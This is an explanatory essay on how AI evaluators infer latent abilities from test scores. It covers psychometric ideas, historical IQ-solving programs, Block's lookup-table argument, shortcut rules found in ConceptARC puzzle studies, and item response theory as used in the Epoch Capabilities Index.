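# How evaluators infer the latent abilities of AI systems and separate them from built-in knowledge

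## What a latent ability is, and why a score alone does not show it

A latent ability of an AI system is a lasting property that nobody can observe directly but that explains and predicts the system's success across many tasks. In the case of arithmetical reasoning, for example, an evaluator sees only right and wrong answers to particular sums, not the ability itself. Developers and evaluators often call such a property a "capability". They need the idea because no test covers every task a system will be used for. A company that wants software to read its contracts, or a government body that wants to know whether a system could help someone attack a power station, has scores on a few hundred tasks but needs to predict performance on thousands of others.

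Much of the vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon founded it early in the twentieth century with a test for identifying children with mental disabilities. Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on seemingly unrelated ones, and he proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern. Psychometricians call one question or task an item, and they call the property a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning, a construct. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. For example, saying that a pupil reasons well requires much more evidence than saying that the pupil got 24 out of 30.

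Skill is a narrower concept than ability. It is how well a system performs one particular task at a given time. A test measures skill, and it is difficult to infer anything more general from the result. Chess is the standard example of this difficulty.

### The chess argument

Suppose a stranger beats everyone at the local chess club. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the stranger must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess that well can probably learn many other things. This inference from skill to general ability depends on the player having had to learn chess, a fact so ordinary that people rarely notice they are relying on it.

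Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without having general abilities. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell had written that chess involves planning, search, memory and several kinds of learning. He was right about people. But as the AI researcher François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), general abilities are sufficient for learning chess but not necessary for playing it. A machine can play by searching through possible moves under rules that engineers supplied. Deep Blue's skill came from the general ability of its engineers, who could have applied that ability to other problems, which Deep Blue could not do.

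Chollet describes this as the difference between a process and its product, where intelligence is the process and skills are what it produces. The two occur together in people, so they are easy to confuse. When an engineer solves a type of IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry the proof of a theorem. AI researchers have long complained that critics say "that's not thinking" whenever a machine masters something new. Chollet uses the same distinction to explain this reaction, since the critics may have noticed that they were looking at a product of intelligence and not the process itself.

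He concludes from this that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks. This conclusion depends on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which he also expresses as a formula. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the specified task is the whole aim, as it is for someone who only wants a machine to play good chess.

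Besides ability, priors and experience can raise a system's skill at a task. Priors are relevant knowledge that the system has before it meets the task, whether programmers coded it by hand or the system learned it earlier. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while it practises. Chollet objects that developers can raise skill by supplying more of either. Deep Blue relied on priors. His example of skill gained through experience is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the team video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

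The extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of many situations. In a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table would master any video game. But the data would not improve its ability to generalize, meaning to handle situations that differ from those it has seen, because the similarity rule alone determines that ability. Chollet therefore asks evaluators to look for developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had seen before.

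### Three machines and their designers

*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Thomas Evans, 1964) describes ANALOGY, an early program that solved a kind of puzzle common in intelligence tests, "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" Someone first had to describe each drawing by hand as a list of coordinates and curvatures. The program then split the figures into parts, worked out relations such as "inside", "above" and "left of", and checked which parts matched after rotation, scaling or reflection. It used these relations and matches to compose a rule that turned A into B. It then loosened the rule until the rule also turned C into exactly one of the answers. If several rules worked, it chose the one that had lost the least detail. In one example, figure A shows a dot above a triangle that contains a rectangle, and figure B shows the rectangle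 to the left of the triangle. The rule is to delete the dot and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one. ANALOGY applied this rule to a different set of shapes and picked the same answer as everyone Evans had asked.

He had not yet run the program on a complete test, but he estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions. The median for American college-preparatory students rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth.

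Chollet treats ANALOGY as a case in which the developer solved the test, which is a little unfair to Evans. Evans stored no answers in the program, which built a new rule for each problem, and the half that built the rules made no use of their geometric meaning. But he chose the relations from which it could build them. He also added a routine, used when the basic method failed, that swapped certain relations for others, so that a vertical change in one pair of figures could match a horizontal change in the next. Evans himself supplied the insight that "above" and "left of" are the same kind of relation. ANALOGY showed that a machine can use geometry and rule-matching alone to answer the kind of question that testers treated as a touchstone of intelligence. Its answers gave no reason to believe that it could find analogies in any other material.

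Forty years later Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, took the point much further with about 960 lines of Perl. Their program searched each question for keywords to identify its type, then ran a routine for that type. For a number sequence it tried patterns common in IQ tests, such as arithmetic and geometric progressions and the Fibonacci series. For a missing piece of a word it searched a word list. On twelve IQ tests it scored between 59 and 112.5, averaging 96.27 against a supposed human average of about 100. Eight of the scores were above 100.

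The scores somewhat overstate what the program could do. People reformatted most of the questions before entering them. The program could not handle matrices, pictures, codes, comparisons or odd-one-out questions, and for questions it could not take, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the average score from guessing, which was a fifth of a mark where there were five options. Still, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) later recalled in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. They explained that its purpose was to show that conventional IQ tests, which psychologists have spent a century fitting to people, do not work for machines, and never to show that the program was intelligent.

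Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also note that the program passed tests it had not seen beforehand. This does not show that it could generalize, because its designers had studied many IQ tests and knew which types of question would come up. For the same reason, its average score cannot mean what the same average means for a person. IQ tests may still measure something in people, and other machines that score near 100 may have more of the ability the score suggests. The program's uneven results were another reason to doubt its average, since it did well on tests heavy in mathematics and pattern-finding and badly on those that called for general knowledge and language.

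*Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, surveyed about thirty programs that take intelligence tests, from ANALOGY onwards. It found that very few attempted more than one kind of test and that many had part or most of the solution built in.

These programs failed as soon as the subject changed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would never fail and would still lack intelligence. He is arguing against the idea, which many readers have taken from Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation, that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, and Block imagines a large team writing out all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the interrogator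 types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each further remark. The machine would converse sensibly but have, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

Block's reasoning still allows a machine to be intelligent, even though every machine has designers. If engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, what it then works out is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even though they owe much of it to their parents. The table doesn't qualify because somebody had already thought of each reply it gives to each conversation. Block compares it to a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that the brilliant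 play is no evidence of Jones's own ability.

The other objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block roughly calculates that an hour's conversation allows about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. At least one philosopher disagrees with him, arguing that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its hidden workings.

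If the argument succeeds, it shows that behaviour never guarantees intelligence, but it leaves open how strong the evidence from behaviour usually is. Nobody could build a lookup table large enough to handle a long run of freely chosen questions, so sensible replies to them remain good evidence that a system is doing something other than looking up answers. A test with thirty fixed questions gives weaker evidence, because anyone can build a table with thirty rows.

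### How a language model comes to hold knowledge

Most disputes over AI scores now concern language models, whose answers nobody writes in by hand. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This leaves traces of facts, turns of phrase and worked solutions in the parameters. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters further using material chosen for a purpose, such as good answers that people wrote, or problems on which they reward the model's successful attempts. In ordinary use the parameters stay fixed, and the model learns about the task at hand only from the prompt, the text it receives at the time, which may include instructions, documents and a few solved examples.

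A model's priors on a new task are what it has retained from pretraining and fine-tuning. Its experience is the instructions, examples and feedback it receives while working on the task.

A test also involves a harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model. It includes the prompts, memory, tools and the control loop that determines when to call the model again and with what input. A harness can contribute its developers' insight to a score, much as the list of relations did in ANALOGY, and evaluators disagree about how much credit the harness should get.

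A language model is harder to judge than any of the three machines. It has far too few parameters to store Block's table, but its training text is so large that even its developers may not know whether a given question was new to it. Evans, by contrast, knew exactly what he had put into ANALOGY. In 2019 Chollet judged that the neural networks of the day were close in kind to the lookup table with a similarity rule. He allowed that their successors might generalize more strongly, but added that high skill alone would not show that they did. Applying his 2019 judgement to the systems of 2026 would require new evidence.

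### Competence, performance and two ways to be wrong

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person or system can do under suitable conditions, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, the sentence "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed" is grammatical English, but almost nobody can follow it at first reading. The usual explanation is that the reader's grammar permits the sentence but their working memory is too limited to process it, so their performance falls short of their competence. In AI evaluation, latent ability means competence, and performance also depends on the wording of the question, the required answer format, the time allowed and the tools available.

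In Block's more extreme version, a paralysed person keeps the capacity to reply intelligently but cannot use it. A machine might also have this capacity but be programmed to believe that using it is against its interest.

This distinction can be misused. Some linguists complain that "performance" became a label for dismissing inconvenient data. Similarly, evaluators who can blame any failure on the test's format will never conclude that a system lacks an ability. A claim of hidden competence needs separate evidence, such as success on the same problem in a different format.

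An evaluator can therefore credit a system with an ability that it lacks. People readily make this mistake. Block recalls a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It used a handful of tricks to turn the user's words back into questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The mistake is easier to make with a test score, because the number looks the same whether a person or a machine earned it.

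Evaluators can also miss an ability that is present. Block feared that judges would reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought was too machine-like. Sanghi and Dowe remark that an intelligent person who spoke no English would struggle with an English IQ test. Similarly, a slight change in the wording of a question could stop their own program from answering a number sequence that it was able to continue. If evaluators withhold hints, tools and familiar formats to make sure that the success is the system's own, some real abilities will not appear. But if they supply every form of help that might be useful, they may measure the effect of the help instead of the system's ability.

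## Kinds of evidence that count towards an ability

Suppose a language model answers 90% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and its developer announces that it can reason mathematically. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that nobody outside the field cares much about the particular problems. People want to know whether the model can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, price their insurance or teach their children.

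The argument from a model's score on these problems to its ability to do a tax return has three steps. First, the score must be a good guide to how the model would score on similar problems. Second, that expected score must reflect mathematical reasoning and not something else. Third, the reasoning must carry over to tax returns. The psychometrician Michael Kane has urged testers since the 1990s to write out their arguments this way, so that critics can see which step is weakest.

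Inferring a model's expected score from its actual score is a sampling problem, so the test items must be typical of their kind, numerous enough and new to the model. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of a benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) that takes its questions from an exam sat without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score is a poor predictor of how well a model would handle larger numbers.

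Statisticians usually treat the remaining error as random, in which case it averages out over many items. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability, objects that AI systems also err systematically. It writes performance on item *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the underlying capability on that item and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are shifts from the input, from settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and from the surrounding conversation. Asking more questions shrinks the average of ε towards zero, but r(h) and g(c) stay the same as long as the settings and the context do. An evaluator who asks ten thousand questions with one prompt therefore learns very precisely how the model performs with that prompt, which can still differ from its underlying capability.

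The last step, to tax returns, requires results from tax returns or similar tasks. The middle step is the hardest, and psychologists have worked on it longest.

### Construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) is the classic account of how to validate a test of something nobody can observe directly. The designer of a typing test can compare the scores with people's typing at work, but the designer of an anxiety test has no direct measure of anxiety to compare the scores with. Cronbach and Meehl proposed spelling out a theory of the laws that link the construct being tested to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this theory a nomological network. A theory of anxiety might predict, for example, that anxious people sleep badly. The tester checks such predictions against the scores, and if one fails, either the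 test or the theory is wrong.

Samuel Messick stressed in 1995 that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. He wrote that an interpretation can go wrong if the test leaves out part of the construct being measured, or if the scores depend on something unrelated to it.

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school word problems, which its makers recommended for probing informal reasoning. A correct answer also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly loses marks for something other than its reasoning. Word problems also cover only a small part of what people mean by logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation of scores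 to logical reasoning.

Their review is the largest check so far of how often benchmark makers supply this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark.

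Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Items came entirely from easily available material in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly from it in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared models with people, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.

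The reviewers counted generously for that last figure, including authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most influential ones.

### Right answers from unintended rules

One way to find out how a system reached its answers is to ask it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier relative of Chollet's ARC tests. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks per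 concept and three test grids per task, for 480 test grids in all. People once did much better than AI systems on it, scoring 91% in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), compared with 52% for the winning program from a public competition and 25% for GPT-4.

By 2025 the lead had gone. Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented the grids sometimes as images and sometimes as text, with a digit standing for each colour. In text, o3 reached 77.1% against 73% for people. (The human figure counts first attempts only, which may explain why it is lower than the earlier one.)

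The researchers also asked each model to state its rule in words. They sorted these rules by hand, along with rules that people had written in an earlier experiment. Some rules captured the intended idea, some fitted the examples but relied on something else, and some did not fit the examples at all.

In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fits every example, even though the digits are arbitrary labels, but it produced the wrong grid on the test. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed a rule about which digits occurred least often, but still got the right answer.

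The table gives the results for models that had a moderate reasoning budget and could run Python code. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
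| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| People, images | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers in text came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The gap is probably real but less certain than it looks, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%, and counting them all as shortcuts, which is surely too harsh, raises it to 26%. People also saw images, so they had no digits to exploit, and nobody has tested them on the text version. But when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct answers also came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

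Scores could also understate the models' abilities. When the models worked from images, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the test grids but produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often stated the right rule but got the size of the grid wrong. Even in text, the ranking depends on what the evaluator counts. Claude's score was 20 points lower than o3's, but both stated the intended rule on about 57% of the grids when right and wrong grids are counted together. Formatting accounted for a small part of the 20-point gap.

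A model's stated rule is only partial evidence of how it solved a puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90% of cases. This agreement rules out many made-up explanations, but a different process could have produced the same grid. When they ran 48 of the test grids three times, the stated rule fell into the same class all three times for only slightly more than half of the grids. The proportions in the table therefore describe how a model tends to behave, not a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

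Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a shortcut. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method lacks generality because people would not use it. In a task about inside and outside, one of Gemini's unintended rules checked whether a cell touched a black region connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues describe this as a stand-in for the concept of containment, but connection to the edge seems a reasonable definition of "outside". Claude's rule for finding the lowest of several overlapping shapes was much worse. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This worked on the examples and would have worked on more grids of the same kind, including the task's other test grids, but slightly different shapes would have exposed it.

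Both rules are evidence against humanlike reasoning, which Beger and colleagues set out to assess, but only Claude's rule is clear evidence against general reasoning. The three models are now old, although the much later GPT-5.2 still lost accuracy on the ARC tests when the researchers replaced the digits with symbols.

### Errors, new tasks and internal workings

Errors can reveal what makes a test hard. On ConceptARC's counting tasks, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%, but on tasks that involve cleaning stray marks out of a picture, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%. Beger and colleagues point out that the counting tasks usually call for a tiny grid as the answer, while the cleaning tasks require the solver to reproduce almost the whole picture. This difference may explain the scores better than the idea that o3 understands number but has a poor grasp of objects.

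An error pattern is most useful when rival explanations predict different errors. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a 2019 case in which BERT, an early language model from Google, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Thomas McCoy and colleagues suspected that it mostly relied on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They wrote items on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, and BERT's performance fell.

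Success on new tasks is stronger evidence if the evaluator knows how new they are. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that produced 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts as the original ConceptARC set. Eight models averaged 31.18% on the new puzzles and 54.39% on the originals. The originals have been public since 2023 and may have been in the models' training data, but the new puzzles may also be harder.

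Each new puzzle had ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.17%. Mondorf and colleagues reasonably conclude that models often fail to apply a rule consistently. The model may have found the right rule in more than 23% of tasks, though, because even occasional errors make it hard to solve all ten grids. A model that always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten only about 35% of the time.

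Researchers can also look for evidence of an ability in a model's internal states. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read the examples for each puzzle. They then tested whether these states were more similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for puzzles that required different ones. At the layer with the strongest effect, this was true in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they matched the puzzles for visual similarity, the figure fell only to 71.6%.

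The model's states therefore carry information about the operation, but the model might not use that information to produce its answer. Mondorf and colleagues accept that their evidence is only a correlation. A better test would be to alter the states and see whether the answers change accordingly. Millière and Rathkopf similarly warn that researchers can find a feature or circuit that contributes little to what a network does.

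### Breadth and correct predictions

Good results on many different tests are stronger evidence of an ability than a good result on one. Kearns argues that individual mathematics benchmarks have flaws, such as wrong answer keys and leaked questions, but that combining many of them should improve the estimate. This works only if the flaws are independent. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, so two tests may agree partly because they share questions. Developers can also get good results across many tasks by writing a separate routine for each, as Sanghi and Dowe did for each type of IQ question.

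If an ability explains success across tasks, an estimate of it should predict results that nobody has seen yet. This is a demanding test, because an evaluator who has misread the scores will usually make wrong predictions. But a correct prediction does not show that the ability caused the result, since model size could also explain it. Larger models do better on nearly everything, and Kearns found that some statistical estimates of "capability" were largely estimates of model size.

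A prediction of a system's performance can also fail even when the estimate of its ability is right. For example, a very cautious system may turn down a good bet whose value it can calculate correctly. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities, where more is always better, from propensities such as risk aversion, where too much and too little can both lead to failure. In their experiments, the two together predicted results better than either alone.

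### What having a capability means

How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends partly on what a capability is, and philosophers and statisticians have given different answers.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They use "trying" in a thin sense that does not require a mind: a model is trying to add if adding best explains its output. To check this, an evaluator changes the question in ways that should change the answer and in ways that should not. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that prints 57 because the user told it to give that answer to every question fails the first check. The evaluator discards answers that were not attempts and asks whether the model's attempts reliably succeed under some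 conditions, such as a particular style of prompt. The evaluator must be careful if few attempts are left, since a handful of easy cases could then be enough to credit the model with the capability.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a system's competence depends on its mechanism, specifically on how general and flexible its computation is. The system does not have to use the same method as a human.

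Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take a statistical view: they define a capability by the success it explains and predicts, without reference to trying or to any particular mechanism. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends a related position and contrasts it with the stricter view of the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. He holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. To meet this standard for a language model, evaluators would have to show that "reasoning", for example, corresponds to a real causal structure inside the network.

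These accounts often agree, but they disagree about a model that has stored the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and does no arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a table of memorised sums is competent at addition, because it cannot handle new cases. But the model passes Harding and Sharadin's check, as long as it recognises different wordings of the question. Harding and Sharadin accept much the same conclusion about Kevin, an imaginary expert on Ming vases. If Kevin has memorised only the vases in the test, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. If he has memorised every Ming vase there is, they think it fair to say that he can. On the statistical view, the table's perfect score is an excellent predictor of its performance on two-digit sums, but not on three-digit ones.

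The opposite case has occurred in real networks. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. The networks formed a general method for the sums, but memorised answers interfered with it at first. Later in training the memorised answers disappeared and accuracy on new sums rose. Millière and Rathkopf would say that such a network was competent before its scores improved. For Harding and Sharadin, that would depend on whether some change of conditions could have stopped the interference. A statistician with only the scores would have estimated the ability as low, which would have been correct for the network's performance at that stage. That estimate would be useful to a buyer who planned to use the network as it was, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to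 train it further.

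## Estimating ability from the scores of many systems

Estimating an ability from scores alone starts with a table in which each row is a system, each column is an item, and each cell shows how that system did on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, calls this table the response matrix. It often has gaps, and the gaps follow a pattern. LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from programming contests, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but about 11% of the cells are empty because the older models took only the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be better, so the empty cells are not a random sample. In tests of agents, a row is usually a model together with its harness, so the estimate for that row partly reflects the harness.

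The methods for reading such a table differ mainly in what they assume about how an ability produces the entries.

### From a percentage to an ability

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, has one equation:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to θ. The true score is the test-taker's average over many equivalent versions of the test. An evaluator who treats a model's 73% on a benchmark as an estimate of how good the model is relies on this theory. On a 100-item benchmark, chance alone can easily move the score by eight or nine points in either direction, and halving that margin takes four times as many items.

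However, a true score is specific to one test. If one system gets 73% on primary-school sums and another gets 73% on olympiad problems, they have the same true score, and the theory offers no way to compare the two systems.

Item response theory gets round this by giving each item a difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the system's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

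P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. That probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

Suppose system A gets 73% on items of difficulty 0, and system B gets 73% on items of difficulty 2. Solving the equation for ability gives θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion correct. For 73%, the logarithm is about 1, so A's ability is about 1 and B's is about 3. The equation also predicts that A would get 27% on B's test and B would get 95% on A's, although neither has taken the other's test.

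In practice, a computer program estimates the difficulties from the same table, by searching for the abilities and difficulties that together make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose a third system, C, takes both tests and gets 88% on A's items and 50% on B's. C must then be two units above A's items and level with B's, so B's items are two units harder than A's. The comparison between A and B depends entirely on C. If C had seen some of B's items in training and scored 73% on B's test as a result, this contamination would make B's items look only one unit harder than A's and lower B's estimated ability from 3 to 2.

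Only differences between values matter on this scale, because adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The statistician therefore has to set the zero by convention, and an ability of 3 means nothing by itself. When all the systems have answered the same items, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as a count of right answers would, so it is useful mainly when they have taken different tests.

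Items differ in quality as well as difficulty. Strong systems may get a badly worded item wrong almost as often as weak ones do. A second item parameter, the slope α, allows for this:

P(correct) = σ(α(θ − b))

An item with a steep slope separates systems just above its difficulty from systems just below it, because the chance of success rises quickly around that level. The slope also affects the ability estimate. If A's 73% had come from items with a slope of 2, its estimated ability would be only 0.5.

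An item is most informative about a system that has a 50% chance of getting it right. When the chance is 95%, the answer carries about a fifth as much information. Adaptive exams such as the SAT therefore match the difficulty of later questions to how the candidate did on earlier ones.

All this assumes that an item has the same difficulty and slope for every system. A memorised item breaks this assumption because it is easier for a system that saw it in training than for an equally able system that did not. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that long interactive tasks may also break it, because an agent's early actions change how hard the rest of the task is. The usual estimates also require that, among systems of equal ability, success on one item does not make success on another more or less likely.

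### Errors that do not average out

Both theories treat whatever is left over as chance. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, take up one of the systematic errors described earlier, the shift s(xᵢ) that comes from the wording of item i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

An ordinary benchmark cannot separate a model's true score, θ, from the effect of the wording, s, because for any constant c, a true score of θ + c with a wording effect of s − c produces exactly the same results. For example, a model that scores 75% might have a true score of 75% and no wording effect, or a true score of 70% and a five-point advantage from phrasing that suits it.

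Adding items does not help if the same people write them. Their habits of phrasing shift scores in the same direction across the whole benchmark, so the effects do not cancel. The proof also applies to item response theory, where the effect of helpful wording is indistinguishable from that of higher ability.

To correct for the effects of wording, Jo and Wilson propose asking each question in many wordings and averaging the results. This works if those effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, which they assume. In effect, they define the true score as the average over all these natural wordings.

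One study tested seven small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on eight tasks that already existed in many paraphrases. It compared each model's score on the original wording with its average score over the paraphrases. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original score was systematically too high or too low. The largest errors were about 15 percentage points in either direction.

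The rankings changed because the same wording helped some models and hurt others. On a task about rhyming words, the original phrasing hurt a Llama model and helped a Qwen model and a Gemma model. In a smaller experiment, Jo and Wilson also found the bias in GPT-4.1, which was much more capable than the other seven models.

These errors are probably not the same size in the models of late 2026. Jo and Wilson expect larger models to be less sensitive to wording on easy material, and they show that a less sensitive model needs fewer paraphrases. The choice of paraphrases is also a weakness of their method. If a language model writes them, it will tend to favor certain phrasings, and the average may not match the questions that users type. Averaging over wordings also does not remove shifts caused by the model's settings or the surrounding conversation.

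### One scale for systems that took different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. It is meant to address the short useful life of individual benchmarks. Weak models all score near 0% on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so each benchmark can compare models only during the short period when they score in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale and placed about 200 models on it. The index grew out of that work, and Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

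The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the one with a slope, where a benchmark takes the place of an item and a score between 0 and 1 takes the place of a right or wrong answer:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability (its value on the index), and D<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>b</sub> are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

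A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the scores, not a model's size, developer or release date. In 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The method starts from very wide ranges for capability and difficulty and finds all the combinations of values that fit the data reasonably well. The published value is the average over those combinations, with a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability.

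The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by giving two reference models set values, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported GPT-6 Astra in the lead at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. With the slopes above, a two-point lead at that level corresponds to about two percentage points on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. It is also smaller than the uncertainty ranges Epoch AI published for leading models of 2024 and 2025, which were about three to five points wide. Older values can also change, because the program refits everything whenever new results come in.

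The index assumes that one number captures a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is too simple. If this were exactly right, the model with the higher value would have the higher expected score on every benchmark. But in Lee's figures, when Epoch AI used only software benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, which reverses their overall order. On mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scored 170. Its overall value of 166 is thus a kind of average that would change with a different selection of benchmarks.

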